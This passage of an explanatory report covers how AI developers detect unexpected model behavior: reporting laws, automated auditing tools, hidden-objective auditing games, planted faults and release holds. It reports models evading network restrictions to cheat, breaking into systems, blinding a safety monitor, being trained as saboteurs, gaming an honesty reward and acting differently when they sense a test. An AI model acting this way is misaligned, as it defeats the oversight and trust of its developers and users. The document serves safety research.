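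Most of the surprises in this history fall below these thresholds. GPT-4o's flattery and the false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not have qualified in California. Even the break-ins during Anthropic's tests probably would not, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to evade oversight. The break-ins are more likely to qualify under the European code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

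The whistleblower protections have similar limits. California protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It would not by itself protect an employee who reported a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. An engineer on a product team who sees something alarming may not be a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation.

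The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. European law requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. These rules provide some of the feedback that people get when they report to the aviation system, but only for reports that fit the legal definitions.

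### Oddities that break no rule

An engineer who sees a model delete six stray files has no violation or catastrophe to report, but she can tell her team. OpenAI also has a voluntary system for disclosing misalignment, which accepts reports of unexpected behavior that broke no law, and Anthropic's staff can comment on drafts of its risk reports. Both channels depend on someone first deciding that the behavior is worth writing up.

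Defined categories could make staff less likely to report what they notice. Staff trained to recognize "critical safety incidents" may take the definition as a guide to what management wants to hear. Categories and forms had a similar effect when NASA classified the October 2002 foam loss as only an "action", and when hospital auditors left "soft signals" out of their reports.

The law could also encourage staff to report more, since it sets a minimum and doesn't stop anyone from going beyond it. An employee with a legal right to report the worst incidents may feel more secure about mentioning smaller ones, and a company that has set up an anonymous channel for those reports can easily accept others through it.

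Developers could find out which effect is stronger by checking their own records for how many staff reports fit none of the legal categories before and after January 2026. If that number fell while the models showed about as much unexpected behavior as before, the categories were probably discouraging staff from reporting anything else. Vague doubts, like those OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o, would probably disappear first. A growing share of reports in the legal categories would not be enough to show this effect, because staff might have added those reports to the ones they usually made.

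## Practices for finding what no test was written for

A reporting channel only helps if someone has noticed something worth reporting. Several practices might help people notice unexpected behavior, or make it harder for a release review to dismiss what they saw. AI developers already use some of these practices, and others come from airports, software testing and scientific research.

| Practice | Known use at AI developers | Best evidence |
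| --- | --- | --- |
| Time reserved for open-ended testing and reading transcripts | Some | Developers' own accounts |
| Automated open-ended auditing | Routine at Anthropic | Experiments on models with planted behaviors |
| Planted faults in everyday review | Research only | Airport screening |
| Reviewers who have not seen the scores | None | Blinding in other fields |
| Written predictions before results | None as a requirement | A survey of researchers |
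| Delaying a release on qualitative grounds | Promised by OpenAI | Individual cases |
| Retiring checks that never change a decision | Occasional | Research on safety clutter |
| Regular publication of odd behavior | Growing | Cases where one disclosure led to another discovery |

### Time to look

A developer can set aside hours for staff to read transcripts or try things with the model without a list of faults to look for, requiring only that they note anything odd. Experiments on exploratory software testing give this practice some support, but no known study compares AI teams with and without such hours.

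Anthropic did something similar while training Claude Mythos Preview. It sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. According to the model's system card, the most notable finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it cheat at its task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

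People reading without such help would probably have missed it. If ten employees each read for four hours a week, at half an hour per transcript, they get through 80 transcripts a week. That gives them a 55% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in 1% of transcripts, but only a 4% chance of seeing one that occurs in 0.05%. They can find common oddities this way, but to find rare ones they need a model to choose which transcripts they read.

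People who find one surprise also may not look for it elsewhere. Anthropic had seen a model break through to the internet during training but did not search its cybersecurity tests for internet access until July.

Time set aside to look for unexpected behavior can fill up with planned work. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent. A team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including a replay of a week of real coding requests and attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leadership approved the model for staff use. The most concerning behaviors appeared only later, when Anthropic monitored that use.

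Anthropic's retrospective gives several reasons. The automated auditor had trouble simulating very long sessions, many of the worst behaviors were rare, and the small group with access could not use the model in as many ways as the whole company later did. The short window also "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures". Anthropic still thinks the exercise was worthwhile and plans to repeat it. But a day with a dozen scheduled assessments leaves little time to pursue something odd, so a developer that wants open-ended exploration should probably schedule it separately. Requiring people to read a set number of transcripts would defeat the purpose, because they can meet a quota by skimming.

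### Automated auditing

Software can probe a model far more often than people can. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model acts out the situation with the model under test over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a run with 181 seed instructions, two auditors and three judges, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each model. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has handed development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, to keep the tool independent of any AI company.

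In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditors against a known answer in an auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team gave a model a hidden goal and trained it to keep the goal secret, and research teams then tried to uncover it. But each person can play only once, because they then know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for reliable statistics.

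In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity with interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents.

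Winning depended heavily on access to the training data and interpretability tools, so an outside assessor who can only chat with a model is at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic also built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations to look for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors but produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used many more planted behaviors in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 14 behaviors, such as flattery and opposition to AI regulation, into four versions of a model, for 56 models in all. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent that could only chat with a model submitted ten guesses, which included the right behavior 35.5% of the time. When the agent could also read the results of a Petri audit, its success rate was slightly lower, at 30.9%.

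Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the seed instructions that came with Petri, which covered a fairly narrow set of situations, mostly opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. With Petri's results, the agent identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified a planted behavior concerning animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The experiment used the first version of Petri. Anthropic has since added 70 seed instructions, but each of those also describes a situation that somebody thought of. The best tool in the experiment, which had a second model write varied fragments of text for the target to continue, raised the agent's success rate to 58%.

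The summary of a good audit can also leave out problems the audit found. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor had to identify which of five models the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. He had two hours and the results of an automated audit with about 700 seed instructions and 2,100 transcripts. He classified all five models correctly; random guessing would do this about one time in 32. The automated summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

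The automated auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the averages hid it, probably because the harmless models also misbehaved in erratic ways. The human auditor found most of his examples by opening the transcripts with the highest scores, and scores for bizarre behavior were useful. In one transcript, an engineer asks for help with a safety monitor that keeps crashing, and the model stops the crashes by making the monitor detect nothing. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and the auditor knew what kind of fault he was looking for. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about finding a kind of misbehavior that nobody has described.

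Another limit is that models may behave better when they recognize a test. Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests, according to its system card. More realistic scenarios reduce the problem. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code, and the average score on their measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. But when Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, the opportunities to misbehave became less obvious and some models overlooked them. A lower rate of misbehavior could therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

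Automated auditing becomes routine if a developer runs the same seed instructions on every model and only compares the averages. Writing new instructions takes staff time, because someone has to think of situations and read the resulting transcripts. In the saboteur audit, two hours of reading by a researcher raised the number of saboteurs found from one to all three.

### Planting faults in everyday work

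Airports regularly test their security screeners with fake threats. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. If a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted, and the screener then examines the bag again without the added image. This measures how many threats screeners catch and counters people's tendency to miss rare targets.

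In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. An earlier study by other researchers found this link in one dataset but not in another.

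Scoring an individual this way takes a lot of work. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. At the airport's planting rate of 2.9%, a screener sees 100 planted images in about 3,400 bags. At the same rate, someone who spends half an hour on each transcript would need 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, to see 100 planted faults. An AI developer should therefore measure a whole team's detection rate, or plant faults more often.

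Planted images also don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third looked unrealistic, either because the image had a visual flaw or because it showed an item where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for badly placed images instead of weapons, especially since some airports reward or penalize them for their scores on planted images.

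The unrealistic-looking images probably inflated the scores only moderately. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted images, so even if they caught all of the 34% that looked unrealistic, they must have caught about 82% of the rest. However, real smugglers may hide things better than the software does.

### Estimating what reviewers missed

Software engineers have used planted faults since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain in a program. The method is often credited to Harlan Mills of IBM. It assumes that reviewers find the same share of real faults as of planted ones:

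estimated real faults = real faults found × (faults planted / planted faults found)

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer hides 20 faulty transcripts among those its reviewers are about to read. The reviewers find 12 of them, or 60%, along with 6 real faults. If they also found 60% of the real faults, the transcripts contain about 10 real faults, and about 4 are still undiscovered.

This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Finding 12 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate between about 39% and 78%, which would put the number of real faults between roughly 8 and 16. If reviewers found no real faults, the estimate would be zero. But if there were two real faults, reviewers with a 60% detection rate would miss both 16% of the time.

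A larger error arises if planted faults are easier to find than real ones. The table keeps the 6 real faults and changes only the share of real faults that reviewers find.

| Share of real faults that reviewers find | Estimated real faults | Still unfound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 7 or 8 | 1 or 2 |
| 60%, the same as for planted faults | 10 | 4 |
| 40% | 15 | 9 |
| 22% | 27 | 21 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 |

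The 22% row is plausible. In AuditBench, the best tool's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted a behavior. With that tool, the agent found the behavior about 85% of the time in models trained on documents describing it. The overall average of 58% implies a success rate of only about 31% in models trained on examples of the same behaviors. If real faults were harder to find than planted ones by the same ratio, reviewers who found 60% of the planted faults would find 22% of the real ones.

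A developer can also overestimate how many faults remain, if the planted faults are harder to detect than real ones. James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche (2005) reported in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* that this seemed to be true of faults people had planted in programs by hand.

The airport study doesn't resolve this. It found that screeners' performance on planted images helps predict which of them will do better on real threats, but the estimate depends on the share of real threats they catch. All the screeners could catch far fewer real weapons than planted ones and still rank in the same order.

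For unexpected model behavior, the worst problem is that people can only plant faults they have thought of. Suppose a model has 8 real faults of familiar kinds, which reviewers find 60% of the time, and 24 of unfamiliar kinds, which they find 5% of the time. Reviewers would find about 6, and the formula would again estimate a total of 10, although there are 32. A developer should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum. Even so, an estimate of at least four unfound faults is more informative in a release review than a statement that reviewers found six and staff fixed them.

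The practice takes time, because somebody has to write convincing faulty transcripts, keep a secret list of them, and remove those transcripts before they affect published results or training. It becomes less effective as reviewers learn what the planted faults look like. The airport in the study replaced at least 10% of its images every year. No AI developer is known to plant faults in its routine transcript reviews, although the auditing experiments applied the same idea to whole models.

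### Reviewers who have not seen the scores

A developer can guard against reassurance from a model's test scores by hiding them from a reviewer until she has written down how worried she is. If she is much less worried after seeing the scores, the difference is a rough measure of how much they reassured her.

Hiding scores has a drawback, since the auditor used high scores to find the saboteurs. Someone other than the reviewer can use the scores to choose transcripts, mix in some random ones, and give them all to the reviewer without the scores. This takes a second person's time, and it stops working if the reviewer hears from colleagues that the model did well, which is likely in a small team close to a release.

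Developers have also tried independent review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes separate reviews by an internal team and by METR. Both groups saw evidence that the published report left out, and both raised doubts about parts of the argument but endorsed its assessment of the risk. Because they knew the report's conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same risk level on their own.

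METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and pointed to some low-severity misaligned behaviors that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR concluded that there might be others. Without planting any faults, two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many remain. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so her 10 are probably about half of the total. That suggests about 20 faults, of which the two have found 16, leaving about 4. If both tend to notice the same obvious faults, this estimate is too low.

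### Predictions before results

Before a test runs, a few staff can each write down a range they are 90% sure will contain the score, and a sentence on what they expect the transcripts to look like. Any result outside the range counts as a surprise, and somebody has to explain it.

Predictions are useful for good results too. When Mythos Preview learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty, the reward would have looked encouraging. Someone who had predicted only a modest improvement would have had a reason to read the transcripts.

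People could avoid ever being surprised by writing very wide ranges. Forecasters have a scoring rule that discourages this. For a 90% range, it is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance of the result outside the range

and a lower score is better. If the result is 74, a range of 60 to 70 scores 10 + 20 × 4 = 90, a range of 40 to 90 scores 50, and a range of 65 to 80 scores 15. Over many predictions, people do best by writing what they believe.

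Three people who each spend five minutes on each of 40 tests need a combined ten hours per release. Even if the ranges are well judged, about four of the 40 results will fall outside a given person's range by chance, so staff will spend some time explaining noise. The practice has become a formality when people copy last month's ranges or explain every surprise with the same sentence.

The evidence that writing down predictions helps developers notice unexpected behavior is mostly indirect. A survey that collected experts' predictions beforehand let researchers establish that emergent misalignment surprised them, but that doesn't show that making predictions makes anyone more observant. It could even make people less observant, as with the AI models that described the pattern they expected in a plot instead of the one it showed. To reduce that risk, a developer could have someone other than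 the forecaster read the transcripts.

### Holding a release on a hunch

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch. There is no known public count of how often this has happened, so it is hard to tell whether the promise changed anything.

Whether a launch proceeds or waits by default matters a great deal. OpenAI's testers had to give a reason to stop a launch that was otherwise going ahead, as did the engineers on the night before *Challenger* flew. Anthropic blocked internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent until research leadership agreed to allow it. This puts the burden of justification on the people who want to proceed, although it didn't help with behaviors that the 24 hours of testing missed.

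A developer could let a few named testers each hold a release for two days without proving there is a problem. The tester would use the time to turn an impression that the model is "slightly off" into a claim that others can check, and managers would then write down why they did or didn't release the model. If testers held five of a company's 12 releases in a year, the delays would total ten days. That seems worthwhile if one hold in several years prevents another release like the GPT-4o update, but a company racing its competitors may disagree.

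The power can fall out of use even if no one removes it. Testers may stop using it after a few false alarms, particularly if colleagues blame them for a late launch. Managers may also get into the habit of overruling them on the second day. A record of each hold and its outcome would reveal both problems.

### Retiring checks

Removing a requirement can free time for the other practices. A developer can ask which result of each check would change a decision, and consider removing the check if nobody can name one.

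The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of AI-run influence campaigns in which a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning so easy that strong models all score high, and because it measured the effect on simulated people. That may be right, but Anthropic needs a better test if a high score doesn't count as evidence of danger and no capable model will get a low one.

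A check that has never caught anything may still be useful. If it has a 5% chance of catching something at each release, it will catch nothing in 20 releases about 36% of the time. Planting the fault it is meant to catch is a better way to find out whether it works, because a check that misses the planted fault needs repair or removal.

Research on safety clutter supports the general idea of retiring checks to free up time, and Anthropic's move from three-month to six-month assessments is a partial example. Neither shows that people use the freed time to look for surprises. The main danger is that a team under deadline will retire whichever check is delaying it, so someone without a stake in the release date should decide which checks to retire.

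### Publishing odd behavior

Developers can base tests on unexpected behavior in other developers' models. After its own models broke into real systems, Anthropic built new evaluations based partly on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, whose details OpenAI had made public. Anthropic also advises people who write seed instructions for Petri to draw on real-world incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a regular process, separate from its system cards, for publishing what it learns about model behavior, with criteria for what it reports and when. It also released the full transcript of Mythos 5's intrusion so that outsiders could analyze it.

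Publication takes staff time, because somebody has to investigate each case and remove confidential details. It may also embarrass the company. A published transcript could end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognize a test based on it.

Regular reports can also make odd behavior seem ordinary. The Mythos Preview system card lists many oddities, including a model that retried a failed action hundreds of times and one that switched languages in the middle of its code. It describes three problems that staff had reported as occurring "in ways similar to what we have seen with prior models." This comparison helps readers see what is new, but it could also hide gradual drift like that seen at NASA. Giving the rate for the first model that showed the behavior next to the current rate would expose such drift and add only one column to a table.
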